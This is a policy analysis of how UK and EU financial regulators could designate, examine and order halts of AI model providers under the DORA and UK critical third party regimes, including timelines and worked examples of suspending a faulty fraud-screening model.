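Much of the argument for designating AI companies concerns what financial firms will depend on in a few years. The Mills Review, an independent study for the FCA, expects that by 2030 much of the critical infrastructure of financial services will run on AI, as HSF Kramer explains. The review also says that concentration among model providers could become a more important source of systemic risk. This forecast would not by itself meet the test in section 312L, which requires the Treasury to judge what a failure of the provider's services could do. But designation takes time, which is a reason to start before financial firms are fully dependent on these companies.

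The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also linked AI to the CTP regime in July 2026, when it warned that rapid advances in the most capable models had increased cyber and operational risks and said this made it more important to put the regime into operation. The warning supports close oversight of the companies that banks rely on. It is a weaker argument for overseeing AI developers, because an attacker can use a powerful model against a bank that has never bought anything from the model's developer.

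A more direct reason is that some banks buy models straight from the developer. No designated cloud provider is party to those contracts, so regulators cannot go through one to get information or press for changes. Even when a cloud provider supplies the model, it may know little about why the model behaves as it does or what the next version will change. The developer could answer those questions, but until the Treasury designates the developer, regulators have no power under the CTP regime to make it answer.

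#### The case for waiting

The Treasury wants to designate only a small number of companies, and AI developers may not belong among them yet. In 2024, the supply of models was less concentrated than the supply of cloud services. If a bank can send the same request to a rival's model, the failure of one developer may not disrupt the bank much.

How easily a bank can switch AI models depends on what it uses them for. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents could probably switch in days. A bank that has spent months testing a model's decisions on suspicious payments would have to test the replacement too, because two models can give different answers to the same request. Some banks will have tested a replacement in advance, but many will not. So the market can look competitive while individual banks remain tied to one supplier for their most sensitive work.

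Officials may also be able to oversee AI through the companies they have already designated. If most banks get their models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the regulators can ask those companies which models they supply and how they would handle a failure, without adding an AI developer to the list of designated companies. This approach depends on the Treasury or the regulators treating the AI service as material, and it doesn't cover models that developers sell directly to banks.

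Designation may also do little to help regulators stop a dangerous model, because both tests mainly measure the harm that would follow if a service failed or stopped. They do not directly measure the harm it might do while working as its maker intended. Under the UK test, a model that wrongly approved fraudulent payments might count as a failed service, but a model that helped criminals attack banks would not obviously do so. A developer whose model was dangerous but little used in finance would therefore fail both tests, and the finance regulators would gain no authority over it. They would be most likely to gain authority over developers whose models banks rely on most heavily, and a blanket halt to those models would do the most damage to finance.

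These arguments make it hard to justify designating every large AI developer now, but they support designating one if enough important firms use its model directly for work they cannot easily move. Nobody outside the firms has reliable UK figures on this use. The register that UK firms must submit under rules that apply from March 2027 should help, and HSF Kramer expects regulators to use it to find candidates for designation. If the Treasury waits for those data and then takes its usual six months, it is unlikely to designate an AI developer before the autumn of 2027. It could act sooner by asking the largest banks directly how they use these models.

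### Whether designation looks like approval

A bank choosing between two AI providers might reasonably feel safer with the one that regulators examine. It might then ask fewer questions about security, accept a weaker contract, or put off planning for a failure. If many banks did this, designation would draw more of them to the same provider and increase the dependence it was meant to control. Undesignated rivals would also find it harder to compete.

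The authorities say designation reflects how much finance depends on a company. The Treasury said in its July letter that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a provider's services. The FCA stressed that banks must still check and manage their suppliers, and a bank's board and senior managers remain accountable for this.

This settles the legal position, but bank staff may still act as though the regulators had vouched for the provider. They know that the regulators can demand information the bank cannot get. If the regulators have examined a provider and taken no public action, a bank's risk team may conclude that the provider has no serious problems. The temptation is probably greater with AI than with data storage, because many firms only partly understand the AI they use and would be glad to rely on someone else's judgement.

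There is little evidence yet on whether designation makes banks less careful about checking providers, since the UK designations are only months old. Supervisors could compare how thoroughly banks check designated and undesignated suppliers, and track whether banks' exit plans for designated providers get worse over time. For an AI service, they could also ask each bank to show that it had tested the model on the bank's own work, because examining the developer can't replace that test.

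## Examining a designated provider

Designation lets regulators question a technology company directly and, if its answers are poor, inspect its systems. In the EU, the Lead Overseer draws up an annual examination plan for each CTPP. The UK regulators have written rules for CTPs and expect each company to start by assessing itself against them. Examiners under either regime could learn a good deal about an AI service, but they would have to choose to look at it, because neither law requires an examination to cover AI.

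### The EU's yearly cycle

Under DORA, the Lead Overseer assesses nine areas of a CTPP's risk management, including the security and quality of services, protection of data centres, governance, testing, incident handling, and how easily customers can move their data and applications elsewhere. Examiners focus on services that support critical or important functions, but can look at others where necessary.

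AI is not one of the nine areas. If a model started giving banks wrong answers about suspicious payments, an examiner could treat that as a failure of quality. Criminals' misuse of a working model would be harder to fit into any of the nine areas.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), a non-binding guide to oversight, explains how the work proceeds over a year:

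1. The overseers assess each CTPP's risks and controls, using earlier examinations, incident reports and what competent authorities have learned from supervising banks.
2. They draft a plan of the year's main examinations and send it to the CTPP, which has 15 calendar days to explain how the plan might affect its customers outside finance.
3. They carry out the plan. They also meet the CTPP's managers and staff and collect documents such as security test reports and technology budgets.
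4. They issue recommendations within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection, and use the findings in the next year's risk assessment.

A yearly plan suits a data centre, which changes slowly. An AI company may replace a model several times in a year, so banks could have stopped using a version by the time examiners finish their report on it. The overseers can depart from the plan when a new threat appears or something goes wrong. They would usually ask for information before deciding whether to inspect.

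Once the plan is in place, competent authorities can take measures concerning the CTPP only with the Lead Overseer's agreement. A national supervisor worried about an AI service would therefore have to persuade the Lead Overseer to act, even if that supervisor's own banks were the heaviest users.

### Requests, investigations and inspections

The Lead Overseer can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A provider may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be incorrect or misleading. It must answer a formal decision by a deadline. The DORA chapter *Managing of ICT third-party risk* allows the Lead Overseer to demand contracts, security audits, incident reports and information about companies the provider has outsourced work to. For example, the Lead Overseer could ask a cloud provider for its agreement with the maker of an AI model to find out whether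 the maker can withdraw the model at short notice.

A general investigation gives examiners broader powers. They can examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, interview anyone else who agrees, and request records of telephone and data traffic. An investigation can cover one provider or compare several. Comparing several would be useful for AI because more than one cloud provider may sell the same model. Each CTPP has its own examination team, and a team that looked at only one provider would see only part of the model's use.

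Inspectors can also enter the provider's premises and examine any system, device or data that contributes to its services for financial firms. They normally give reasonable notice, but can arrive unannounced in an emergency or if notice would make the inspection ineffective. If the provider opposes the inspection, the Lead Overseer can impose daily penalty payments and must warn the provider that competent authorities may require financial firms to end their contracts with it.

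During an inspection, officials may seal premises, books or records, but DORA allows this only for as long as the inspection needs it and only to the extent necessary. The power seems meant to preserve evidence. Sealing a data centre could stop an AI service running inside it, but a provider that lost its service this way would have a good case for asking the Court of Justice to review the decision. Sealing one building might not stop the service, because a large cloud company could probably run the same model from another.

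### The examination teams

The EBA is Lead Overseer of all nineteen CTPPs, so it formally adopts the plan, decisions and recommendations for each. The three ESAs share the day-to-day work more evenly, through oversight staff they have pooled under a joint director since October 2024. EIOPA describes the arrangement as a single directorate working as "one team".

A CTPP's Joint Examination Team draws staff from the ESAs and the supervisors of the CTPP's customers. The national cybersecurity authority that supervises the CTPP under separate EU law can also choose to send staff, as can a national authority from the country where the CTPP is established. A member of the Lead Overseer's staff coordinates the team.

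Team members must have expertise in ICT and operational risk, but nobody on the team has to know how to test an AI model. An expert in backup power for data centres may not be able to tell whether a developer tested its model properly. The Oversight Forum can seek advice from independent experts, which would help. The Lead Overseer can also consider certificates and audit reports that the provider supplies. These may save time on ordinary security questions, but a certificate for a cloud service would not show how a model behaves when it screens a particular bank's payments.

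The European Supervisory Authorities finished setting up the examination teams by the end of 2025 and drafted plans for 2026, the first full year of examinations. The teams are still learning how the designated providers work.

### Why inspectors need permission abroad

Several of the largest CTPPs are American, and the people who build their AI models may work outside the EU. A public authority normally needs another country's permission to carry out an official inspection there, because an inspection is an exercise of state power. It also cannot easily force a foreign company to open a building abroad.

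DORA deals with this by making inspections abroad a last option. The Lead Overseer must first be unable to get what it needs from the provider's EU subsidiary or its premises in the Union. It can then inspect abroad only if four conditions are met:

- it needs the inspection to do its job fully and effectively;
- the inspection relates directly to services for financial firms in the Union;
- the provider consents;
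- the relevant authority in the host country has received official notice and has not objected.

Inspectors also have fewer powers abroad. They can enter premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to speak. But they cannot summon the provider's representatives, request telephone and data-traffic records, or seal anything.

The ESAs must also agree working arrangements with the foreign authority, although these create no legal obligations for the EU or its member states. Before signing a memorandum, the ESAs check that the authority's confidentiality rules match the EU's. In September 2026, EIOPA's oversight page listed only UK authorities as having passed this check, which could help with an inspection in London but not with one in California.

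A provider that refuses an inspection does not appear to face a penalty, since its consent is one of the conditions for inspecting. The Lead Overseer must then rely on the documents it has, record what it could not check, and account for those gaps in its recommendations. This gives a provider with good controls a reason to let the inspectors in, but one with something to hide might reasonably prefer a critical recommendation based on incomplete evidence.

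This limit probably matters less for AI than it first appears, because much of the evidence is digital. The ESAs expect a foreign CTPP's EU subsidiary to have the authority and technical means to obtain information from the rest of the group. A developer can send test results and records of model changes without anyone travelling. But engineers who released a model may have had doubts they never wrote down, and examiners would find it harder to learn about those from a distance.

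### What penalty payments enforce

The Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty payment on a CTPP that withholds required information, obstructs an investigation or inspection, or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. The payments do not enforce the recommendation itself. On a plain reading, a provider that made none of the recommended changes to an AI service would owe nothing if it reported this fully and truthfully.

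The maximum daily payment is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. A provider with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could have to pay up to €1 million a day. Payments stop when the provider complies, and can last no more than six months. This provider could therefore pay at most about €182 million, or about 0.5% of its yearly turnover.

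The Lead Overseer might also set a lower figure, because it must consider how serious the failure was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how well the provider cooperated. For a very large company, the publicity may be worse than the payment, because the Lead Overseer must publish every payment it imposes unless doing so would seriously endanger financial markets or do disproportionate damage to those involved.

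Payments also cannot start until the provider has had at least 30 calendar days to comply after receiving notice of the demand, and the Lead Overseer must hear its side before imposing them. That delay is acceptable in a yearly examination, but it would not help an examiner who needed to know the same day what a malfunctioning model was doing.

### The UK's rules for providers

The UK regulators can make binding rules for CTPs, which the Lead Overseer cannot do for CTPPs. *PS16/24* (2024), a joint policy statement from the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA, sets out the final rules. Its six Fundamental Rules require a CTP to act with integrity, use due skill and care, act prudently, manage its risks effectively, organise its affairs responsibly, and deal openly with the regulators.

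More detailed operational requirements cover areas including supply chains, cyber security, changes to systems, incidents and the ending of services. The Bank of England's *SS6/24* (2024) explains how the regulators expect CTPs to meet them. These requirements apply to a CTP's AI service only if the authorities have counted it as one of the company's material services.

If they have, the requirements on supply chains and system changes are probably the most useful. A cloud company that sells another developer's model would need to understand how the developer tests new versions and what would happen if the developer withdrew one. The duty to deal openly with the regulators should also lead a CTP to tell them about a serious fault in a model before they ask.

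Each CTP must assess its own compliance every year and report the result to the regulators in writing. It knows its systems better than any examiner does, but it has an interest in describing them favourably. The regulators will probably learn most from self-assessments they can compare with other evidence, such as incident reports or what banks say about the same service.

CTPs must also carry out scenario tests, rehearsing a serious failure such as the loss of a data centre. According to Solicitors Journal's *Concentration risk*, the requirements aim to ensure that providers can deliver their services through "severe but plausible" disruption. A provider could do well in such a test by keeping its AI model running, without ever having practised switching it off. To prepare for a halt, the regulators would need to ask for a different scenario, such as withdrawing a model from every financial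 customer within an hour and later restoring it without losing any work.

### How the UK regulators can check

Section 312P of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000) lets each regulator require information from a CTP, from other companies in its group and from whoever controls it. If the Treasury has designated an Irish subsidiary that signs the contracts, the regulators can still demand information from an American affiliate that trains the model. They may ask only for what they reasonably need for their work on CTPs. A company with no presence in the UK could also be slow to answer.

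The regulators can also obtain a report from an independent expert, whom the Act calls a skilled person. This may be the best way to examine an AI service, because the regulators could use someone who tests models for a living. For example, the expert could run a bank's past payments through two versions of a model and compare the results. An expert who understood both models and payments and did not depend on the large providers for other work would be hard to find.

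If circumstances suggest that someone has broken a requirement of the regime, a regulator can appoint investigators with wider powers to question people and demand documents. The investigators can question people who have no connection with the CTP if they think this necessary. This is a narrow exception, because regulators generally cannot use the regime to make an undesignated AI developer answer questions. It would apply only where a breach was already suspected, for instance if a cloud company seemed to have hidden a fault in the developer's model.

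The UK regulators need a warrant to enter premises without permission, and they or their investigator must give sworn evidence to get one. Section 312P gives them no general right to inspect a provider that has done nothing wrong, so routine visits depend on cooperation. In practice, a CTP's duty to be open with the regulators makes refusing awkward. The EU's Lead Overseer can order an inspection without suspecting a breach, so it has the stronger power for routine inspections inside the Union.

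A UK regulator must consult the other two before using any of these powers, which should stop a CTP from getting three versions of the same question. The EU procedure is more elaborate, because the Lead Overseer coordinates with the other ESAs and consults a forum with members from every member state. The UK regulators should therefore be able to question a provider faster, though this has yet to be tested on an AI service.

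### Staff, fees and what each side wanted

The ESAs' annual report for 2025 gives no figures for the staff or budget of their oversight work, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly they can examine nineteen companies. Money may not be the main constraint, because the Lead Overseer charges CTPPs fees that must cover all its necessary costs, including those of the examination teams and any independent experts. The fees are proportionate to turnover, and the ESAs prepared to collect them from 2026. A company that applies to join the list pays a fixed €50,000 with its application.

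Qualified examiners are probably scarcer than money. National authorities have to lend specialists to the examination teams while also supervising banks' own technology under DORA. Anyone who can examine an AI model could also find well-paid work at the companies being examined.

The UK started overseeing CTPs before deciding how to charge them. According to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026), the regulators opened a consultation on 24 November that runs until 19 January 2027. It covers four questions:

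- what principles should govern the charges;
- what measure of a provider's business to base them on;
- what fee model to use;
- how to calculate each fee.

The measure used to set fees could matter a good deal to an AI developer. If the regulators based fees on total turnover, a developer with a huge general business and a few important bank customers might pay more than a specialist payments company that far more banks relied on. A fee based on income from finance would more closely reflect how much the sector depends on each provider, but the regulators would need reliable figures for that income.

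The UK regulators' consultation already requests data on income from systemic services, both from critical third parties (CTPs) and from other companies that think they may be designated. If an AI developer replied, the regulators would learn something about how much the financial sector relies on it. But a developer that hoped to avoid designation would have little reason to reply.

The consultation on the rules drew 62 responses. Financial News reports that providers already wanted to limit the cost of compliance, while financial firms wanted CTPs to be more accountable and to share more information. The regulators changed the draft rules in response but did not consider the changes significant, according to CMS's *BoE/PRA/FCA/HMT*.

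Both sides had a point. Detailed reports on every service would be expensive and might make the few important facts hard to find. But a bank cannot plan for the withdrawal of an AI model unless the provider tells it how much notice to expect and whether an older version would stay available. Providing this information would cost little compared with a full audit, so the regulators could reasonably require it even while keeping other demands light.

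The first four companies designated in the UK all expressed support for the regime's aims when their designations were announced. Google Cloud said it was confident that the regime would improve resilience, given "effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement", as quoted in Business News Wales' *UK Financial System Strengthened With New Safeguards for Major Technology Providers*. The examinations will show how supportive the companies remain when regulators ask them difficult questions.

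### What an examiner needs to know before a halt

Even after a year examining a provider's governance and security, an examiner might not be able to predict what would happen if its AI service stopped. Predicting this requires more specific knowledge, some of which the provider does not have.

| What the examiner needs to know | Power in the EU | Power in the UK | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
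| Which financial functions use the service | Lead Overseer's request by decision; competent authorities question financial firms | Information demand to the CTP; the regulators question financial firms | Bank operations, such as payments and trading |
| What the service's agents are doing | Inspection of live systems and activity records; competent authorities question firms | Information demand or skilled-person report; the regulators question firms | AI engineering, and knowledge of the tasks the agents perform |
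| Whether an earlier version can be restored | General investigation of test and release records | Self-assessment, scenario test or skilled-person report | Software releases and model testing |
| What customers can use instead | Competent authorities question firms; Lead Overseer examines how easily customers can move | The regulators question firms and require tests from the CTP | Business continuity |
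| Who outside finance would lose the service | Provider's own statement, or a request by decision | Information demand, if reasonably needed for CTP oversight | Other sectors, such as health and energy |

What the agents are doing is probably the hardest of these to establish. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software. Suppose a bank's agent handles refunds by reading a complaint, checking the account, sending the money and closing the case. If someone halts the model after the agent has sent the money but before it has closed the case, staff may find the case open and pay the customer again.

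The AI provider might see the requests that the agent sent to the model, but not the payment, which happened in the bank's own systems. The bank can see the payment but may not know that a halt is coming. An examiner would need records from both, and somebody able to match them. In the EU, the Lead Overseer and the bank's competent authority would have to work together, since neither has direct authority over both companies. The UK regulators oversee the CTP and supervise the bank, so they could at least question both.

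A partial halt is possible only if the provider can restore an earlier version of the model. The provider must still have that version and enough computing capacity to run it, customers' software must still work with it, and it must be free of the fault that prompted the halt. Examiners could check this in advance by asking the provider to switch a few test customers back to the previous version. If the provider had deleted that version or needed a week to restore it, a regulator would have to choose between leaving the faulty model running and stopping the service completely.

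The provider knows more than anyone else about its customers outside finance. DORA lets it explain how the Lead Overseer's actions might harm them, both when the yearly plan is being drafted and before a recommendation is issued. A provider that wanted to avoid interference would have an incentive to describe the harm as severe. The Lead Overseer could demand usage records to check, but finance specialists would struggle to judge how a hospital would cope without the model. They would need to ask health authorities, which have no formal place on the examination team.

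Overseers could collect most of these facts before any emergency. A CTPP already sends them periodic reports, which could include a list of the AI models it offers to financial firms, the versions in use and the time it would take to restore an older version. The provider could update the list whenever a model changed. An examiner could use the list to find out whom to ask, but it would not show what agents were doing at a given moment.

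Outsiders cannot easily tell whether examiners have started asking such questions. The European Supervisory Authorities do not publish their recommendations to CTPPs, and in September 2026 EIOPA's oversight page contained rules, guides and application forms but no examination results. If a provider cooperated with an examination of its AI service, the first public sign might be a change in the terms on which it sells the model to banks.

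## Ordering a halt under EU law

The Lead Overseer cannot order a critical technology provider to stop a service, but it can recommend a change. If the problem remains, Article 42(6) of DORA lets the competent authorities, as a last resort, order banks and other financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. Such an order would stop the firms that received it from using a faulty AI model, but the provider could still sell the model to hospitals, retailers and any bank whose own supervisor had not acted.

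### What the Lead Overseer can recommend

A recommendation can concern any of the nine areas of risk management that the Lead Overseer assesses. DORA's official text, on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, gives four examples:

- security and quality requirements, including how the provider releases updates;
- the terms on which the provider serves financial firms;
- subcontracting that the provider is planning;
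- a request not to enter a further subcontract, if the subcontractor is outside the EU, the work concerns a critical or important function, and the Lead Overseer sees a clear and serious risk.

The example about updates is probably the most useful for AI. The Lead Overseer could recommend that a cloud company keep the previous version of a model available to banks for some months after each release. The other examples concern future subcontracting, so they might help keep a new model out of a cloud company's catalogue but would do little about one that banks already use.

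The list is not exhaustive, so if a model kept approving fraudulent payments, the Lead Overseer could probably recommend that the provider withdraw it from financial firms. A recommendation to withdraw it from everyone would be much harder to justify. The ESAs' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) excludes problems in services to customers outside finance from the scope of oversight, and the Lead Overseer must try to minimise disruption to those customers. If the provider can run a separate version for financial firms, it can follow the recommendation without affecting anyone else. If it runs one version for all its customers, it must either change the service for everyone, including hospitals, or refuse to follow the recommendation.

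The overseers state the outcome they want and a timetable for reaching it, and let the provider choose the method. The ESAs mention three to six months for short-term actions and up to one or two years for complex ones, by which time an AI company might have replaced the faulty model twice.

### The steps from a finding to a suspension

After examiners finish an investigation or inspection, the Lead Overseer has three months to adopt recommendations, and must consult the Oversight Forum first. Within those three months, it must also give the provider 30 calendar days to submit evidence of how the recommended changes would affect customers outside finance and to propose ways of limiting any harm. The provider should already know roughly what the recommendations will be, because the examiners discuss preliminary ones with it at a closing meeting.

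The Lead Overseer sends the finished recommendation to the provider and to the competent authorities of the financial firms that use it. The provider has 60 calendar days to answer. If it intends to comply, it must also submit a plan with deadlines, and the Lead Overseer can later demand progress reports and a final report. The Commission's rules on this appear in *Information from critical ICT third-party service providers after the issuance of recommendations* (2025), a copy published by the Swedish consultancy Springflod.

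A provider that does not intend to follow a recommendation must explain why. The Lead Overseer may accept the explanation and amend the recommendation. If the explanation is inadequate, or the provider never answers, the Lead Overseer must publicly name the provider and describe the type of non-compliance. It can withhold this notice only if publication would do disproportionate damage to those involved or could seriously endanger markets or financial stability.

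The competent authorities inform financial firms of the risks that the Lead Overseer has identified, and the firms must take these into account. If an authority thinks a firm has not done enough, it can warn the firm that it may order a suspension. Under joint guidelines from the ESAs (2024), the authority should inform the Lead Overseer before sending this warning. The Lead Overseer then has ten working days, or less in an urgent case, to assess how a suspension might affect the provider.

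If the bank still has no suitable contractual arrangements to deal with the risk, the authority can order it to suspend some or all of its use of the service until the provider has dealt with the problem. A partial suspension could cover one version of a model, or only the model's ability to release payments without human approval. Where necessary, the authority can order the bank to end the contract.

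Whether an authority can order a halt depends on how each bank has responded to the risk. Suppose forty banks use a fraud-screening model that the provider refuses to repair, and thirty of them have staff check every payment the model clears. An authority would struggle to show that these thirty had ignored the risk, so it could probably suspend the model only at the other ten. Article 42 is therefore a poor tool for removing a model from the whole financial sector.

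### How long a faulty AI service could stay in use

The wording of Article 42(4) leaves the length of the last stage uncertain. If the bank lacks suitable arrangements, the authority warns it "of the possibility of a decision being taken, within 60 calendar days" of the bank receiving the warning. This could mean that the bank has 60 days to make suitable arrangements before the authority can decide. It could also mean that the authority has 60 days to decide, and may do so as early as the third day if the bank is clearly not going to act.

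The grammar of the provision reads more like a deadline, since the 60 days seem to describe when the authority takes its decision. A waiting period would better suit the purpose of the warning, because a bank can rarely renegotiate a contract with a large cloud company in three days. The ESAs' guidelines refer to authorities that intend to adopt an "urgent decision", which would make little sense if every authority had to wait two months. But the guidelines cannot change the law, and a bank that wanted more time could argue for the waiting period in court.

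Suppose examiners inspect a cloud provider and find that the newest version of its fraud-screening model approves payments it should block. The provider disputes the finding and refuses to withdraw the version. The table assumes the Lead Overseer, the provider and the authority each use all the time available, and the bank needs 30 days to change its systems after receiving an order. If the 60 days are a deadline, the table also assumes the authority gives the bank a week to respond to the warning.

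| Step | Time allowed | Day, if the 60 days are a waiting time | Day, if the 60 days are a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners finish the inspection | | 0 | 0 |
| Lead Overseer issues its recommendation | 3 months, including 30 days for the provider's evidence | 90 | 90 |
| Provider refuses | 60 days | 150 | 150 |
| Authority warns the bank, after the Lead Overseer's assessment | 10 working days | 164 | 164 |
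| Authority orders a suspension | 60 days, on either reading | 224 | 171 |
| Bank stops using the model | The time the bank needs (30 days here) | 254 | 201 |

So the bank would stop using the faulty version about six and a half to eight and a half months after the inspection ended. The inspection itself would add to the delay. The Lead Overseer normally gives competent authorities at least three weeks' notice of who will carry it out, although it can give less notice in an urgent case.

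The authorities could move faster. The Lead Overseer might draft its recommendation in five days and issue it on day 35, after the provider's 30 days to send evidence. If the provider sent its evidence early, the recommendation could probably come sooner. An authority that treated the case as urgent might warn the bank on day 40 and, on the deadline reading, order a suspension about a week later. On the other reading, it would have to wait until day 100.

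The fast version has a legal weakness. An authority deciding on a suspension must consider how serious the provider's non-compliance is, and Article 42(8) links this to reports on what the provider has done about the recommendation. On day 47 the provider would still have nearly seven weeks to answer, so it could object that it had not yet failed to comply. The Lead Overseer can shorten the periods in the guidelines, such as the ten working days, but not those in DORA itself.

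A provider that agrees to the recommendation may delay a suspension longer than one that refuses. If the overseers allow six months for repairs, the work is due around day 270. An authority would find it hard to justify suspension, which is a last resort, before then unless the provider was clearly falling behind or the bank was doing nothing to protect itself.

### When a suspension does more harm than the fault

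Before ordering a suspension, a competent authority must take into account the type and size of the risk that the provider has left unaddressed. It must also consider:

- how serious the non-compliance is and how long it has lasted;
- whether it has revealed serious weaknesses in the provider's management and controls;
- whether it has made a financial crime easier;
- whether it was intentional or negligent;
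- whether a suspension would endanger the continuity of the bank's own business, despite the bank's efforts to avoid disruption;
- the opinion of the national authority responsible for the provider's cybersecurity, if the competent authority has asked for one.

With a fraud-screening model, the criteria on crime and continuity can conflict. In an invented example, a bank's model examines 10,000 unusual payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. The faulty version catches 150 of the frauds and approves the other 50. If the bank switches it off, staff can check only 2,000 payments a day, which would include about 40 of the frauds if chosen at random.

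The bank then has to decide what to do with the other 8,000 payments. If it lets them through, about 160 frauds succeed each day instead of 50, so the suspension roughly triples the fraud it was meant to reduce. If it holds them, it stops the fraud but delays 7,840 legitimate payments, and the backlog grows every day. The authority would do better to suspend only the faulty version, provided the bank can return to the earlier one. The authority would need to check this before issuing the order.

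A halt is easier to justify when the fault is worse or the work matters less. If the model had begun sending customers' account details to strangers, a day of delayed payments would do less harm than letting the leak continue. If the bank used the model only to summarise internal reports, staff could write the summaries themselves during a halt.

Authorities must also give banks the time they need to adjust their contracts and carry out their exit plans without harming their resilience. DORA sets no minimum or maximum for this period. It might be a few hours for a bank with a tested alternative, or many months for one that has built its payment systems around the provider. The provider must cooperate fully with the bank during a suspension or termination, which should prevent it from obstructing the bank's move away.

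The Lead Overseer's duty to protect customers outside finance matters mostly at the recommendation stage. Ordering a bank to stop using a service has little direct effect on a hospital that also uses it, because the service stays on. But if many banks left at once, the provider might decide that the model was no longer worth running, or might have to repair it in a way that changed it for every customer. The Lead Overseer could identify these risks during its ten-day assessment of the effect on the provider.

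### Who would have to act for a halt across the EU

Each competent authority can give orders only to the firms it supervises. DORA lists seventeen groups of authorities by the kind of firm they oversee, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms. The European Central Bank (ECB) is the competent authority for the largest banks in the euro area, so it could give orders to a large part of the banking sector by itself. National authorities are responsible for smaller banks, insurers, investment firms and most other firms.

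If small firms in all 27 member states used the service, at least 28 authorities would have to act, one in each country plus the ECB. The number would be higher because some countries divide financial supervision among several bodies. Each authority would also have to consider its firms individually and warn those that had not dealt with the risk. Some authorities might reasonably decide that their firms did not need a suspension.

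The competent authorities might also need the Lead Overseer's agreement, which Article 33(5) requires for measures concerning a CTPP. A suspension order is addressed to a bank but also affects the provider, so it is unclear whether this rule applies.

Recital 93 of DORA supports the view that an authority needs the Lead Overseer's agreement before ordering a suspension, since it calls for authorities to agree "any measures" with the Lead Overseer in advance. But the recital is mainly about avoiding duplicate monitoring of providers, which is a different activity from protecting a bank. The ESAs also describe the Lead Overseer's assessment of a planned suspension as non-binding, which would be odd if the Lead Overseer could block the order anyway. I still expect a cautious authority to get the Lead Overseer's agreement, because a provider could otherwise use the uncertainty to challenge the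 order.

The Lead Overseer has some ways to get the authorities to act alike. If two or more of them plan different measures over the same provider, it should point this out to them. When a severe risk affects many firms in several countries, the Commission rules reproduced in Springflod's *Preamble Recitals* (2025) also let it ask the authorities how exposed their firms are. It could use their answers to show a hesitant authority that its banks face the same danger as banks elsewhere.

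Article 42(7) also allows the Lead Overseer to issue opinions to the competent authorities, but only if the provider has refused a recommendation because it favours a different approach, the refusal may harm many firms or a significant part of the sector, and warnings from individual authorities have not produced a consistent response. The opinions are confidential and non-binding, though an authority that already wanted to act could use one to support its reasoning. Because they come only after separate warnings have failed, they are of little use in the first weeks of a problem.

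### Faster and blunter routes

#### Ordinary supervisory powers

Competent authorities have general powers under Article 50 to enforce DORA against financial firms. They can require a firm to correct a breach, or to stop, temporarily or permanently, a practice they consider contrary to DORA. If a bank knew its model was approving fraudulent payments and still let it work unsupervised, the bank might well be in breach of its duty to manage technology risk. The authority could then order the bank to stop the practice, without a recommendation to the provider or a 60-day warning.

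A national authority can also use this route for providers that the ESAs have not designated. If a bank buys a model directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which was on the first list, Article 42 does not apply, but the bank's own duties do, and the authority would not need the Lead Overseer's agreement. Designating an AI developer could therefore slow a national authority's efforts to stop banks using the developer's model, even though it would help the authorities understand the model better.

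The ordinary powers have limits. The authority has to find a fault in what the bank is doing, which is difficult if the bank has sensible safeguards and the danger comes from something else, such as criminals using the same model. The authority must give reasons, and the bank can appeal. In some countries the authority may have to apply to a court. If the provider is a CTPP, the bank could argue that the authority is using Article 50 to avoid the safeguards in Article 42. The authority could answer that it is correcting the bank's own breach, which it may do whoever the supplier is.

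DORA also leaves in place the powers authorities have under the laws for each type of firm. For banks, these powers come from EU banking law, including the rules under which the ECB supervises the largest banks. They may be quicker to use than Article 42 where they let a supervisor deal directly with a risk inside the bank. But their conditions differ by type of firm, so an authority could not assume that a power it has over banks would also work for insurers.

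An authority may not need a formal order, because a bank that is told a model is faulty will often switch it off itself. The bank can normally stop sending requests without ending the contract, and DORA requires contracts to allow termination when a provider has shown weaknesses in its risk management, as *Managing of ICT third-party risk* sets out. A supervisor who telephones the ten largest users might achieve more in an afternoon than Article 42 could in six months. This approach may fail with banks that cannot manage without the model or do not believe the warning.

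#### Termination after a refused inspection

A CTPP that opposes an inspection may lose its contracts with financial firms, and the ESAs treat unjustified conditions on an inspection as opposition. A provider that let examiners into the building but refused to show them its records of model changes would therefore risk losing those contracts.

DORA does not set out a separate procedure for these terminations. Article 39(7) mentions termination only as a possibility that the Lead Overseer must tell the provider about, while Article 42(6) links suspension and termination to risks identified in a recommendation. An authority might therefore have to wait for the Lead Overseer to issue a recommendation about the refusal, or rely on its ordinary powers. It could argue that it cannot supervise a bank properly when nobody can examine the bank's main supplier.

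Ending contracts would also be a drastic response to a refusal, because it would remove every service they cover, including storage and payments systems that had no faults. An authority would have to consider the harm to its banks here too, so the threat is more believable against a provider of one replaceable AI model than against a cloud company that holds most of a bank's data.

#### The subsidiary requirement

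Article 31(12) is the closest thing in DORA to an automatic cut-off. A provider based outside the EU has 12 months after the ESAs designate it to set up a subsidiary in the Union. If it does not, financial firms may no longer use its services. A company designated in November 2025 has until November 2026.

The bar applies to all EU financial firms at once and covers every service from that provider, so no authority has to show that a particular service is dangerous. But it depends entirely on whether the provider has an EU subsidiary, so a developer with a dangerous model and a subsidiary in Dublin would not be barred. The authorities also cannot bring forward the date the bar takes effect in an emergency.

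Legislators wanted the subsidiary mainly so that the Lead Overseer would have someone in the Union to deal with and could enforce penalty payments there. They did not require providers to move their computers, so an AI developer could set up a subsidiary in Ireland and keep running its model from the United States.

The rule is unlikely to affect the largest cloud companies, which already have European subsidiaries. It could matter more to a young AI developer whose only office is in California and who sells to European banks. If the developer decided that the EU financial market was not worth the cost of a subsidiary and oversight fees, those banks would have up to a year to replace it. The Commission must review the requirement by 17 January 2028, including its effect on European firms' access to foreign services.

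### Whether recommendations have any force

Recommendations can look weak because a provider faces no penalty for refusing one. Authorities can stop its service only by acting through its customers, who may suffer more than the provider does. The more heavily banks depend on a service, the less likely an authority is to suspend it, so the threat is weakest against the providers that the regime exists to oversee.

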